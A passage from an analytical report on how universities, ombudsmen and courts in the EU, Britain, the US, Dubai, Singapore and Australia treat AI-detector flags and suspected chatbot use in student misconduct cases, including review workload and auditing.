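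The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's summary that the law now provides "a right of challenge with safeguards". According to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, human involvement means a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. An appeal after the zero is on Ines's record therefore can't make the original decision a human one, though it can provide one of the safeguards she is owed.

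The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the final guidance in summer 2026. The ICO is keeping the previous guidance available until then (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026), although that guidance interprets an article that Parliament has replaced. Organisations seem to need guidance, since the ICO's draft impact assessment from May (2026) cited evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

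A panel that always follows the score could fail both the British and the European tests. The university would then need an exception to make the decision at all in the EU, while in Britain it would need to provide the safeguards. A British university that already offers a hearing and an appeal on request may have most of these in place.

### Due process at American public universities

American law starts from the student's right to a hearing. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states, including public schools and state universities, to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court considered Ohio pupils whose schools had suspended them for up to ten days without a hearing. It held that a school must tell the student what the charge is and, if the student denies it, explain the evidence and listen to the student's side. An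 informal talk within minutes of the incident can be enough. The Court added that longer suspensions and expulsions may require more formal procedures.

An instructor who tells Ines "the software gave you 64%" has arguably explained the evidence but given her almost nothing to answer. How much more a public university owes her depends on the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. A court weighs the person's interest, the government's interest, including the burden of extra procedure, and the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, including how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk.

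The 890 flags from the earlier example show how this weighing might work. Suppose the university convicts on the flag alone, and a student argues that it should first hold a half-hour conversation with everyone accused. The conversations would take 445 hours. On the earlier figures, they would clear 60 of the 90 innocent students but also let off 80 guilty ones. That is about seven and a half hours of staff time for each wrongful finding avoided, which is easy to justify if the penalty is a suspension and harder to justify if it is a workshop.

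*Mathews* is less useful to a student whose writing the software repeatedly misclassifies. The Court said that due process rules should fit most cases, not the rare exceptions, so a university could defend its procedure by pointing to a low average error rate.

*Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978) requires less procedure for academic judgments than for disciplinary ones. A medical school had dismissed a student for poor clinical work, and the Supreme Court held that it did not owe her a formal hearing, because judging a student's performance requires an expert to evaluate a whole body of work. A cheating case depends on what the student did, and the Texas Supreme Court, for example, has treated a dismissal for cheating as disciplinary. But instructors can easily exploit this distinction. An instructor who believes that a chatbot wrote an essay could fail it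 for a shallow argument instead of charging the student with cheating, and few judges would want to interfere.

Judges defer to academic judgment because teachers are experts, but that reason does not apply if the teacher has only copied a percentage from a report. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed judges to overturn an academic decision when those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". A student could cite this ruling against an instructor who failed an essay because of its automated score, but would need evidence that the score was the reason.

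Students face two further obstacles. First, the Supreme Court has never settled whether a university student has a constitutional interest in staying enrolled. In both *Horowitz* and *Ewing*, it assumed that the student had one and then ruled for the university. Second, a single grade of zero is much less likely than an expulsion to trigger due process.

The courts in these cases did not consider whether the decision-maker must be human, because nobody had proposed an automated one. *Goss* describes a discussion between a student and a disciplinarian. A university might argue that a chatbot met this requirement if it explained the evidence, let the student respond and could change its conclusion. Software that suspended a student as soon as a score passed a threshold would not meet it, because the student would have had no chance to reply.

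### Private universities and state laws

The Fourteenth Amendment does not bind private universities. Courts usually treat a private university's student handbook as a contract, or ask whether the university followed its own rules and avoided acting arbitrarily, as the New York court did when it ruled against Adelphi. A private university therefore owes a student a human decision mainly if it has promised one. A university that writes "a panel will determine responsibility" in its code has arguably promised more than a vote to confirm a score. A university could promise less in its code, and its students would then have to rely on its general duty not to act arbitrarily.

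State laws on automated decisions rarely help students. The most relevant rules are in California's privacy regulations, which apply to automated decisions from January 2027 and count suspension and expulsion as significant decisions. A business that lets technology replace human judgment in significant decisions must give notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This definition is more concrete than what Article 22 or the British act provides. But the regulations apply only to certain for-profit businesses, which excludes public universities and most private ones. Colorado's 2024 AI act covered decisions about access to education and offered an appeal with human review where feasible, but lawmakers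 postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

### Ines's essay under each test

The table compares two ways of giving Ines a zero. In one, the instructor enters it as soon as the automated score appears and waits to see if she complains. In the other, a panel hears her and bases its decision on the two invented references, giving reasons that would justify the zero without the score.

| Legal test | Zero entered because of the score | Zero after a hearing about the references |
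|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 of the GDPR | Probably unlawful without an exception, if the zero affects her seriously enough | Lawful under this article, since people made the decision |
| EU AI Act, point 3(d) | Probably does not apply, because the essay is coursework | Probably does not apply |
| Britain, Articles 22A to 22D | Can be lawful if she receives the safeguards | Outside the rules on automated decisions |
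| US public university | A zero alone may not trigger due process; a suspension without a hearing would violate it | Should satisfy *Goss* if she saw the evidence and could reply |
| US private university | Depends on what the handbook promises | Safe if the panel followed the handbook |

Real cases often lie between these two. Suppose the instructor sees the score, reads the essay for five minutes, feels that it sounds like AI and enters the zero without looking up any of its references. In the EU, the outcome would depend on whether the instructor had drawn strongly on the score, and a record of entering zeros for nearly every essay above 60% would be good evidence that they had. A British university could point out that the instructor acted before the decision took effect and was free to reject the flag, but it would still have to persuade the regulator that reading the essay for five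 minutes, with no new information, was meaningful involvement. At an American public university, the instructor could probably satisfy *Goss* by showing Ines the report and listening to her reply before entering the zero, even if they then gave the score far too much weight.

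## What do appeal bodies and courts look for?

Ombudsmen and judges rarely decide the facts of a misconduct case again. They mostly check whether the university followed a fair procedure and gave adequate reasons, and they leave academic judgment to academics. They may therefore set aside a finding against a student who cheated, or uphold one against a student who didn't.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, reviews complaints from students who have already used their university's own appeals. It can't decide what mark a piece of work deserves. According to the OIA's *Annual Report 2025*, when a disciplinary investigation has gone wrong, the ombudsman usually recommends that the university set the outcome aside and repeat the process from the point of the error, rather than speculating about what the result would otherwise have been.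 The university may then reach the same conclusion.

### Six complaints to the ombudsman

On 15 July 2025 the OIA published a note on complaints about AI, along with six anonymised summaries, which share the title *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). Five of the students had faced a misconduct charge, and the sixth accused a marker of using AI. "Justified" means the OIA upheld the student's complaint.

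| Student | Reason for suspicion | What people at the university did | OIA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | Detector report on an essay | A panel read the student's written defence and compared the essay with other work. Zero, with any reassessment capped at a pass | Justified |
| International student, coursework | Turnitin's AI detector | Held a viva. Zero and a compulsory resubmission | Justified |
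| International student, module assignment | Turnitin's AI detector | Held a viva, then a panel read the transcript. Module retake, 10% off the degree mark and a reflective essay | Partly justified |
| Postgraduate, essay | Turnitin's AI detector and apparently invented references | Upheld the charge, largely because of the references. Failed module, with resit marks capped | Settled |
| Dissertation student | Unspecified concerns | Held a viva, in which the student admitted using AI, then a panel. Zero | Not justified |
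| MBA student | The student's own detector result on a marker's feedback | Considered the marker's account and stood by the feedback | Not justified |

In the autistic student's case, the OIA accepted that the panel had examined the essay itself and not just relied on the detector. But the panel hadn't shown the student all the work it compared the essay with, so the student couldn't comment on the differences. It also hadn't properly considered the student's notes and planning, and it gave too few reasons for the finding and none for the penalty. The student had pointed out that the software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university later accepted as the student's own. An earlier false flag is about the best evidence a student can have that a detector is unreliable on their writing. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

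The student who resubmitted coursework had seen none of the evidence before the viva. The examiners asked about the subject but gave the student no chance to explain how they had done the assignment. Even if the examiners judged the answers fairly, the viva did not settle who had written the work, yet the university relied on it alone. The student objected that a long time had passed since submission and that they had thought Grammarly was allowed. The university replied only that the grounds for appeal "had not been met".

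In the third case, the university said that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA read the full transcript and found only that the student had used Google to look up synonyms. The university never asked for notes and drafts, although its rules required it to. The OIA also criticised the university for not considering whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The evidence for that weakness is old, and newer tests of other commercial detectors found no such difference, but the university could have said so in its decision. A separate finding of collusion stood, because someone else had given the student more help than the proofreading policy allowed.

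The postgraduate said the faulty references were recording errors, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university may have had good reasons to disbelieve this, but the OIA couldn't find them in the decision. The university acknowledged that its decision lacked detail and offered to consider the case again.

People examined all four of these cases after the software flagged them, and most of the faults were theirs. They withheld evidence, misreported an answer, ignored drafts or failed to explain themselves. The OIA did not conclude in any of the cases that the score was wrong. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) presented the rulings as criticism of universities that relied too heavily on detection software, which was only part of what went wrong.

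The OIA decided against the dissertation student. The university required students to declare any AI use on a form, and this student hadn't, although an earlier misconduct process had drawn the student's attention to the rules. The panel had considered draft notes and the student's written and spoken replies as well as the admission. The student was disappointed to receive no credit for honesty, but the OIA found the penalty proportionate.

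In the MBA student's case, the university defended its marker by arguing that AI detectors don't give conclusive results. The OIA agreed that the marker's account of how they had worked deserved more weight than the detector's result, and noted that a second marker and an external examiner had checked the assessment. The decision is sensible, but a university that uses this argument to defend its staff should also take a student's account of their own work seriously.

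### An expulsion without a detector score

Courts have upheld severe penalties when the university had evidence besides an automated score and the student had a proper hearing. Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an eight-hour qualifying exam in August 2024 under rules that allowed course materials but no AI tools. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), the graders thought his answers didn't match his earlier writing and noticed ideas his classes hadn't covered. They compared the answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and some identical wording.

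In a 35-page response, Yang denied using AI. An advocate represented him before a panel of five staff and students, and he could question witnesses and present evidence, but the chair stopped the advocate from generating new ChatGPT answers during the hearing. The panel unanimously found Yang responsible, the university expelled him, and a vice provost rejected his appeal. The expulsion also ended his legal right to stay in the United States.

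On 31 October 2025, a federal court in Minnesota dismissed *Yang v. Neprash*, in which Yang sought reinstatement and more than $4 million. The court held that he had received due process because he had detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal, and that courts should interfere with academic discipline only in extraordinary cases. LCW describes the dismissal as without prejudice, meaning that Yang could sue again, but this can't be true of every claim. *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge dismissed with prejudice the claim that the expulsion was arbitrary.

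The Minnesota Court of Appeals also upheld the expulsion, on 2 February 2026. Brown (2026) explains in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the university's panel had not relied on AI-detection evidence. It had trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. The court asked whether substantial evidence supported the panel's conclusion, which is easier to show than the conclusion itself.

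Some of that evidence is weaker than the result suggests. Most people are bad at recognising AI writing, and nobody seems to have tested whether these graders were exceptions. Exact matches with ChatGPT could be strong evidence if they were long and unusual, but two people answering the same technical question will often use the same stock phrases. The graders could have checked for this by comparing ChatGPT's output with other candidates' answers, or with exams from before ChatGPT. Yang also complained that the university had shown the panel an AI-probability score. The panel members may have set the score aside, as they were supposed to, but the experiments on anchoring give some reason to doubt that they could ignore it completely.

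Steptoe, an American law firm, contrasts Yang's case with Newby's successful one against Adelphi, where the professor had used a detector. The two cases also differed in procedure. Yang had an advocate, a full chance to answer the evidence and an appeal to someone new. The officer who ruled against Newby also decided his appeal, and the court found that Adelphi had not considered evidence he submitted. A university that replaced Turnitin with a professor's own judgment of the style but kept Adelphi's procedure would still risk losing.

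### Invented references in Dubai and Singapore

In Dubai, a master's student lost his lawsuit even though the court's expert could not establish that he had used AI. Gulf News' *Expert finds fabricated legal rulings and false references in master's thesis* reports that the university first accused him in December 2023. Two months later, an investigator concluded that he had generated parts of his law thesis with AI and copied other material without proper acknowledgement. The university dismissed him and rejected his appeal. He sued, and the Court of Appeal appointed an expert, who found references and court rulings in the thesis that were inaccurate or did not exist.

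On 29 October 2026, Dubai's Court of Cassation upheld a student's dismissal from his university. He had argued that detectors were unreliable, but the court held that this did not invalidate the other evidence. It also rejected his claim for 100,000 dirhams in compensation, because such a claim requires wrongdoing and the dismissal was lawful.

His better objection was that the reason for dismissing him had changed. Emarat Al Youm's *مراجع «ذكاء اصطناعي» وهمية تضع طلبة جامعات أمام المساءلة الأكاديمية* (2026) reports his argument that faults in the references were a different matter from the university's original charge. The court replied that it could consider other academic violations if they fell within the scope of the case and the evidence supported them. That is reasonable for a court deciding whether a thesis was honest, but it is hard on a student who prepared a defence against an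 accusation of AI use and then lost because of faulty references. The OIA would more likely have sent such a case back so that the university could make the new charge and hear the student's reply.

Abdullah Majid Al Badwawi, a legal adviser, told Emarat Al Youm that a panel has to consider how serious and frequent the errors are, and listen to the student's explanation, to distinguish an invented source from a mistake in citing a real one.

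An appeal panel at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore drew this distinction. NTU (2025) says its School of Social Sciences began investigating three students in April 2025 because their assignments cited sources that didn't exist. The case didn't start with a detector score. All three students received zero on an essay for which the professor had banned AI.

The first student told Mothership, in *2 NTU students who allegedly used GenAI appeal 'academic fraud' penalty* (2025), that she had used an online tool only to alphabetize her citations. By her account, a panel agreed that this wasn't generative AI, though NTU replied that the consultation wasn't meant to reach conclusions about her case. The university then convened an appeal panel that included AI experts. In July, NTU (2025) announced that the panel had upheld a student's zero after finding 14 false citations or pieces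 of data in her essay, too many and too serious to be typing errors. Because the false citations were misconduct in themselves, the dispute about the sorting tool no longer mattered much.

This also explains why invented references were enough in Singapore but not in the postgraduate's complaint to the OIA. NTU's panel stated how many errors it had found and why it rejected the innocent explanation. The British university had similar evidence and may also have been right, but it never explained why it didn't accept the correct sources the student had supplied.

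NTU's handling of the second student's case was less convincing. It refused her request for an appeal because she had admitted using ChatGPT. She said she had used it to sort citations and do background research, and that the rule banned AI only in the "development or generation of the essay". Background research may well count as development, but her admission established only what she had done, not whether the rule forbade it, which an appeal panel could have settled quickly.

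### Reversals and a disability claim

University appeal bodies have more freedom than courts because they can reassess the evidence. At the University of Houston-Downtown, Mark Pieterson, a business student, failed a music appreciation course after the professor decided he had copied AI-generated text into journal entries and discussion posts. FOX 26's *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* reports that the same professor rejected his first appeal and the department chair rejected his second. A committee of four deans then ruled for him because of concerns about the "reliability and consistency" of the evidence.

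Asking the professor to look again is an easy way to correct a misunderstanding, but it isn't an independent appeal. Pieterson got an independent appeal only because he persisted after two refusals, and a student who had stopped after the first refusal would still have the F.

A case at the University of Michigan may give students another way to challenge the evidence. An undergraduate with generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder says her instructor accused her three times in one term of using AI for course papers. The university put her on disciplinary probation and required a 1,000-word reflective essay, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). She sued in February 2026, alleging violations of two disability laws and a denial of due process.

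In her complaint, as described in The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues*, the student says her clinicians had warned that her conditions could give her writing a formal tone, meticulous structure and consistent style that look artificial. She also says that stressful live questioning is especially hard for her, which would make a viva a poor test of her honesty. She alleges that the instructor had publicly worried that grading had made him paranoid about AI.

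She also alleges that the instructor gave a chatbot her own outlines and content and treated the similar output as evidence against her. If so, the comparison was almost worthless, because a chatbot that expands a student's outline will produce an essay with the same points in the same order. Minnesota's graders made a fairer comparison by giving the chatbot the exam questions but nothing Yang had written.

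Dorsey (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 a federal judge allowed a student to proceed with disability discrimination claims against her university. The ruling doesn't establish that she wrote the papers or that the university discriminated against her, but it could make universities more careful about treating a writing style as suspicious after a student has given a medical explanation for it. A court that considers only whether she had notice and a hearing might never consider that explanation.

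### Six recurring tests

Reviewers in these cases repeatedly raise much the same points. The OIA's *Casework note* covers them in the most detail. The table applies its advice to Ines's case and adds the requirement of an independent appeal.

| Test | What the university should do | In Ines's case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | State in writing which rule the student may have broken, and why | Charge her with citing two articles that don't exist, separately from any charge of using AI |
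| Disclosure | Share all the relevant evidence in good time, including detector reports | Send her the report with the 64% score, the searches for the articles and any earlier essays used for comparison |
| Chance to respond | Let the student explain how they worked as well as what they know | Ask about her nine days of drafting, not only about the Corn Laws |
| Engagement | Consider the student's evidence and explain why any of it fails to persuade | Explain what the version history proves about her prose, and why it doesn't excuse the references |
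| Reasons | Explain the finding, the penalty and why no lighter penalty would do | Explain why carelessness about two sources deserves a zero and not a warning |
| Independent appeal | Give the appeal to people with no earlier part in the case | Keep her instructor and the first panel out of it |

The note also advises that a university relying on file metadata should tell the student what it thinks the data show, and that one holding a viva should allow for the time that has passed since the student did the work. A university that suspects only part of an essay should identify that part. This would have helped the third student in the OIA's summaries to see what the panel was objecting to.

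Courts don't apply all six tests equally strictly. Yang complained that he received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of his hearing. The Minnesota Court of Appeals was satisfied because he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months and could challenge the evidence at a full hearing. The OIA upheld the autistic student's complaint partly because the panel had withheld some of the essays it used for comparison. An ombudsman judging good practice can expect more than a court deciding whether a procedure was lawful, so universities would do better to plan for the ombudsman's standard.

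Appeal bodies and courts differ most on how far a university must justify the penalty. The OIA wants to know why lesser penalties were unsuitable. In Minnesota, it was enough that the code permitted expulsion and that the panel had explained why trust between Yang and his professors could not be restored. The Dubai court went further and held that, once the university had proved a violation for which its rules allowed dismissal, arguing that the penalty was disproportionate could not undermine the decision.

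A panel can pass all six tests and still be wrong. If its members share the graders' misplaced confidence that they can spot AI prose, they can give full notice, hear the student out and write clear reasons for finding an innocent student guilty. The tests make such a mistake easier to find, because the student can respond to a stated reason and another reviewer can check it.

### Students who never contest a finding

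These cases are a poor guide to how often universities get things wrong, because so few students take a case this far. The OIA received a record 4,234 complaints in 2025. About 5% of them, roughly 210, concerned academic discipline, which includes ordinary plagiarism. The OIA says its AI cases have not grown rapidly, although its *Sharing learning from complaints* describes them as a "small but growing number".

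Four of the five accused students in the OIA's summaries won at least in part or received a settlement, but 61% of all its complaints about academic discipline in 2025 ended as "not justified". The OIA publishes summaries to teach universities, so it has good reason to choose cases in which something went wrong.

Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists 14 internal cases for 2024/25. The college found 12 of them proven, and in those cases it gave three students zero for the whole academic year and expelled one. Fourteen cases are too few to tell whether the college examined the evidence carefully or usually accepted the accusation.

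Many accusations never reach even an internal hearing. Randfield (2026) reports in *Increased academic misconduct cases attributed to AI use* that the ombudsperson at Toronto Metropolitan University found some instructors had penalised students without referring them to the integrity office. The third student at NTU had a ten-mark deduction raised to a zero and decided not to contest it (Malay Mail, 2025). A student at Louisiana State University said she had admitted using AI because she needed her grades for a scholarship and denying it would have prolonged the process (Black Enterprise, *LSU Community Is In Shambles Due To AI 'Cheating' Allegations*), but her university's records would count the admission as a confession.

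Law students are the most overrepresented group among the OIA's complainants, which the ombudsman thinks may reflect their confidence with formal procedures. Lawyers cost money, and a student who sues may also lose their privacy. In July 2026, the judge in the Michigan case refused to let the student sue under a pseudonym, although the student feared that publicity about the accusation and her mental health would harm her career as a doctor.

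Innocent students may also be more likely to complain than guilty ones. In the earlier example, 720 correct accusations and 30 false ones remained after instructors had talked to the flagged students. If 10% of the innocent students and 2% of the guilty ones complained to an ombudsman, the ombudsman would see about 14 guilty students and three innocent ones. Innocent students would then make up 17% of the complainants, compared with 4% of everyone accused. The ombudsman's figures would not include the other 27 innocent students.

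## How many flags can people review properly, and how is the system checked?

Few students appeal, so a university will catch most of its false flags at the first review or not at all. For a proper review, someone has to reread the essay, check the references, look at drafts, talk to the student and write down reasons. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays with a 10% base rate, the software flagged 890. At three staff hours per case, reviewing them would take 2,670 hours.

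Three hours per case is not a generous estimate. Khaleel, Harte and Saddler, in *The financial impact of AI on institutions through breaches of academic integrity*, calculated staff time from 2,075 misconduct cases since 2019. A case that needed a viva took 56 minutes of academic time and 106 minutes of administrative time, or 2.7 hours. Even that looks low, because two academics usually attend the half-hour viva. Their attendance alone would take up the 56 minutes, leaving no time to read the essay, unless the study counted the chair's time as administrative.

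### Raising the threshold, sampling or hiring

A university that can't spare 2,670 hours can investigate fewer flags by raising the threshold. The table assumes this would lower the detection rate from 80% to 60% and the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%. The 60% and 0.1% figures are invented.

| Policy | Essays investigated | Staff hours | Honest essays among them | Rule-breaking essays among them |
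|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 890 | 2,670 | 90 | 800 |
| Every flag above a higher threshold | 609 | 1,827 | 9 | 600 |
| A random third of the original flags | 297 | 891 | 30 | 267 |
| A random third above the higher threshold | 203 | 609 | 3 | 200 |

Most flags in this example are correct, so raising the threshold saves time largely by leaving another 200 rule-breaking essays unflagged. The stronger reason to raise it is that only nine honest essays would lead to an investigation, instead of 90.

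Random sampling saves more time and is fair to flagged students, provided the university drops the other two-thirds of the flags completely. A rule-breaking essay would then have a 27% chance of leading to an investigation. A student who handed in ten such essays would have roughly a 95% chance of facing at least one investigation, if the chances were independent. Spending one hour on every flag would take the same total time as spending three hours on each of a third of them, but would leave reviewers little time to talk to anyone.

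Investigating the 890 cases would take 2,670 hours, or about 1.7 full-time jobs, and would cost about £85,000 at Khaleel and colleagues' rates. Those cases come from 10,000 essays, which 1,000 students could produce in a year. On the same assumptions, a university with 20,000 students would need about 33 full-time investigators, or fewer if one investigation covered several essays by the same student. Cases also arrive in batches after each deadline, and clearing 890 flags within six weeks would take 13 people working on nothing else. At York, where panel members have hours set aside for this work, one of Nowak's interviewees described "firefighting" when 10 to 13 cases came in at once.

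If a university doesn't decide how many cases it can handle, its staff will ration them informally. In *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the University of Melbourne student magazine Farrago, a tutor says that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a serious check for AI takes about two hours. The tutor also describes backlogs of several months and pressure to refer fewer students. Whether a student faces an inquiry may then depend on how busy or stubborn the marker is.

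### Nearly 6,000 cases at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) had far more cases than its staff could handle promptly. Internal documents listed nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated" but acknowledged that referrals had increased. She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

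These figures are hard to reconcile. If the other three-quarters of referrals were all confirmed breaches, and half of those did not involve AI, then more than a third of all referrals were unrelated to AI, rather than a tenth. Either the leaked share is too high, as Broadley suggests, or many AI referrals ended in a different finding or an informal warning.

The figure of 6,000 at ACU is a disputed count of all misconduct cases, including plagiarism and real AI misconduct, and 90% is the share related to AI. The Daily Perspective's *How Australian Universities' War on AI Cheating Became War on Trust* (2026) misreported these figures, claiming that ACU had wrongly accused 6,000 students and that 90% of the cases were overturned or unsubstantiated. A dismissal doesn't prove that a student was innocent, and nobody outside the university knows how many of the accused were.

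A paramedic student whose essay Turnitin had scored at 84% asked for further evidence and received the same essay without the highlighting. Broadley said that ACU immediately dismissed any case based only on the detector, but emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone. ACU's guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, may help explain this. It told staff to add other evidence to every referral but listed the absence of typing errors as a possible sign of AI use, so a lecturer in a hurry could meet the requirement with any carefully proofread essay.

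According to the internal documents, the university knew about problems with the detector for more than a year before dropping it. ACU (2025) announced that it would "pilot turning off" the tool from 17 March 2025, while keeping the text-matching reports. In September, students were still complaining on social media about being accused of using AI. The university continued to expect lecturers to report suspected AI use, so switching off the detector removed only one source of weak cases.

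### Harm before any finding

ACU took six months to clear Madeleine, a final-year nursing student. During that time her transcript said "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she didn't get a graduate job. She can't prove it, but an employer choosing between two similar applicants has a reason to prefer the one with a complete transcript. The university told another student that ten weeks was "well within the timeframe allowed", and cited the number of referrals and a shortage of staff. Randfield reported that a Toronto Metropolitan University student accused over an essay for a summer 2025 course was still waiting on 16 March 2026.

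Louisiana State University received 1,488 misconduct cases of all kinds in autumn 2025, and 693 were still open on 14 January, according to WBRZ's *Navigating AI, students flagged for misconduct wait for hearing* (2026). If the office took about 20 weeks to close the other 795, it would need four more months at that rate to clear the backlog, even with no new cases. One first-year student was waiting for a hearing because Turnitin had scored her essay about a personal experience as 100% AI. Without credit for the course, she was a part-time student on paper and risked losing two scholarships.

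With a queue that long, an innocent student may be better off confessing in December than waiting until April, even if they are sure of winning. The LSU student in Black Enterprise's report gave much the same reason for admitting AI use.

LSU's rules probably lengthen the queue of cases awaiting review. The Reveille, its student newspaper, reports more than 1,000 AI-related cases in one semester and says that a professor can refer a student based on a Turnitin percentage alone, without meeting them. Such a referral takes the professor a few minutes and the integrity office several hours. If professors had to talk to students first, they would resolve some cases themselves and send the office better evidence for the rest.

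A student at the University of Melbourne first heard of a misconduct allegation four months after handing in an essay. The evidence was inconsistent referencing and a Turnitin score above 50%. By the student's account in Farrago, the online hearing lasted about five minutes and consisted of one question, whether the student could think of a reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The student also heard there that the technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation a week later. The outcome was probably right, but a student can't explain why software reacted to their prose, and someone could have weighed such thin evidence before accusing anyone. The university says that a Turnitin report alone is not enough for an allegation. The student union's advocacy service says that training and policy changes in 2025 have improved matters.

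Research on how accusations affect students is only beginning. Curtis and White (2026), in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, describe a survey that asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced a misconduct investigation. Twenty-two had, and they rated how they had felt at the time. More than half recalled extremely severe anxiety, at a level typical of the top 2% of the population, and half recalled severe depression symptoms. Only three were in the normal range for depression, anxiety and stress. Some said they felt worse the longer the process went on.

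Curtis and White are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause. The study can't establish that, because the students were remembering their symptoms and some may have been struggling already. Student Voice AI's *Students recalled severe distress during misconduct proceedings* (2026) also notes that recalled symptoms aren't clinical diagnoses. If "more than half" means 12 of 22, the true share among accused students could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Even at about a third, the harm would be serious. A panel that never convicted an innocent student would still put the students who wrote the 90 honest flagged essays through an investigation, and no appeal could undo that.

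A university can reduce this harm without deciding cases any faster by releasing a provisional mark and keeping the open case off the transcript that employers see. It has a better reason to withhold a final degree, which is harder to take back, so final-year cases should be heard first. A time limit would help if the university had to close overdue cases in the student's favour, as long as any delay the student caused didn't count towards the limit.

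### Flags that nobody opens

Overloaded staff may also leave flags unreviewed. In May 2021, ProctorU (2021), an American exam-proctoring company, announced that it would stop selling services in which software alone monitored the exam and the university had to review the flagged recordings. By its own data, institutions reviewed about 11% of flagged sessions, and it cited a separate audit at the University of Iowa that found 14%. The company estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam for 150 students could take nine hours, or less than four minutes per student.

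These figures are more than five years old, and ProctorU had a commercial reason to publicise them, because it was moving its customers to a service with human proctors. But they make it doubtful that a policy of human review means anyone reviews the flags. An unopened flag does a student no harm if nothing follows from it. It is still unfair if an instructor happens to open one student's flag while about eight others with flags hear nothing. Random sampling would also leave many flags unopened, but the university would choose the cases by a rule it could publish.

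### Argus and the ranked list

Staff can also start with the most suspicious cases. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, describe a tool that ranks students in a large C programming course at Purdue University. Students work on a university server that saves a version of their code each time they test it. Argus searches those versions for language features that the course hasn't taught, odd comments, and bursts of at least 30 new lines at 15 or more lines a minute. It gives less weight to signs that are common across the class, then adds them all up into a score. Argus leads staff to evidence of how the code was written, which they can inspect and the student can explain, whereas an essay detector's report highlights suspicious prose.

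In spring 2026, three staff members independently reviewed the 300 highest-ranked students, plus anyone in the top 150 for a single assignment, and then met to reach agreement. Each spent about eight hours on the review, at a median of 1.5 minutes per student and five minutes or more for borderline cases. They concluded that they had enough evidence to pursue 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first midterm exam. A 90-second review may be enough to open a case, but it is too short to decide whether the student committed misconduct. At three hours per case, the 267 cases would still take 801 hours.

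Racovan and colleagues insist that a high score is never evidence of misconduct, but the ranking could still encourage automation bias. Staff worked from the top of the list down and found enough evidence against all but four of the top 150 students. Either the ranking was excellent, or reviewers expected to find cheating and were too quick to find it. Their policy of giving students extreme benefit of the doubt should have reduced this risk, and they did accept innocent explanations in the four cases, such as a burst of text copied from the assignment itself. But although the three reviewers were independent of one another, they all worked from the same ranking and the same highlighted passages.

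The average score was 1.1 in 2020 and 0.5 in 2022, before capable coding chatbots were widely available. In 2026 it was 11.9. The students whom staff decided to pursue averaged 61.9% on supervised exams, while the rest averaged 73.5%. This is good evidence that Argus detects a real change in the class, but weaker evidence about individuals, because a class with a low average can still have a few high scores. The highest scores in earlier years were 40 to 45. Students who already know how to program or are repeating the course may use features that it hasn't taught yet.

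Nobody reviewed the old files by hand. Staff could mix 100 of them from 2020 and 2022 into the current list, shuffle it, hide the ranks and total scores, and count how many students from those years they would pursue for using a chatbot. At the median pace, this would take each reviewer two and a half hours. Reviewers could still see the highlighted passages, which account for most of the time saved, but the highlighting could sway their judgment.

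### What an audit should measure

Universities need tests like this because a low reversal rate can mean either good flags or rubber-stamping. Suppose two universities each have the 890 flags. At one, careful reviewers uphold 750 of them, including 30 against honest students. At the other, reviewers uphold all 890, including the 90 false ones. If a tenth of the students wrongly found guilty appeal, and the appeal panels reverse two-thirds of those findings, the careful university reverses two findings and the other reverses six, both below 1% of the flags upheld. If the second university's appeal panel also follows the score, it reverses nothing, and its reversal rate is lower than the careful university's.

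Dismissals before a finding are more informative than appeals. The University of Georgia's *Annual Report on Academic Honesty Cases* covers 1,090 reports in 2024–25, 51% of them related to AI. Students appealed 20 times, and only one appeal led to a finding of no violation. But 289 cases had already been dismissed after a discussion with the student, and 58 more were withdrawn before a discussion, so nearly a third of the accusations failed. The report doesn't separate the outcomes of AI cases from the rest. Another 704 cases ended with an admission, and some students may have admitted a violation just to get it over with.

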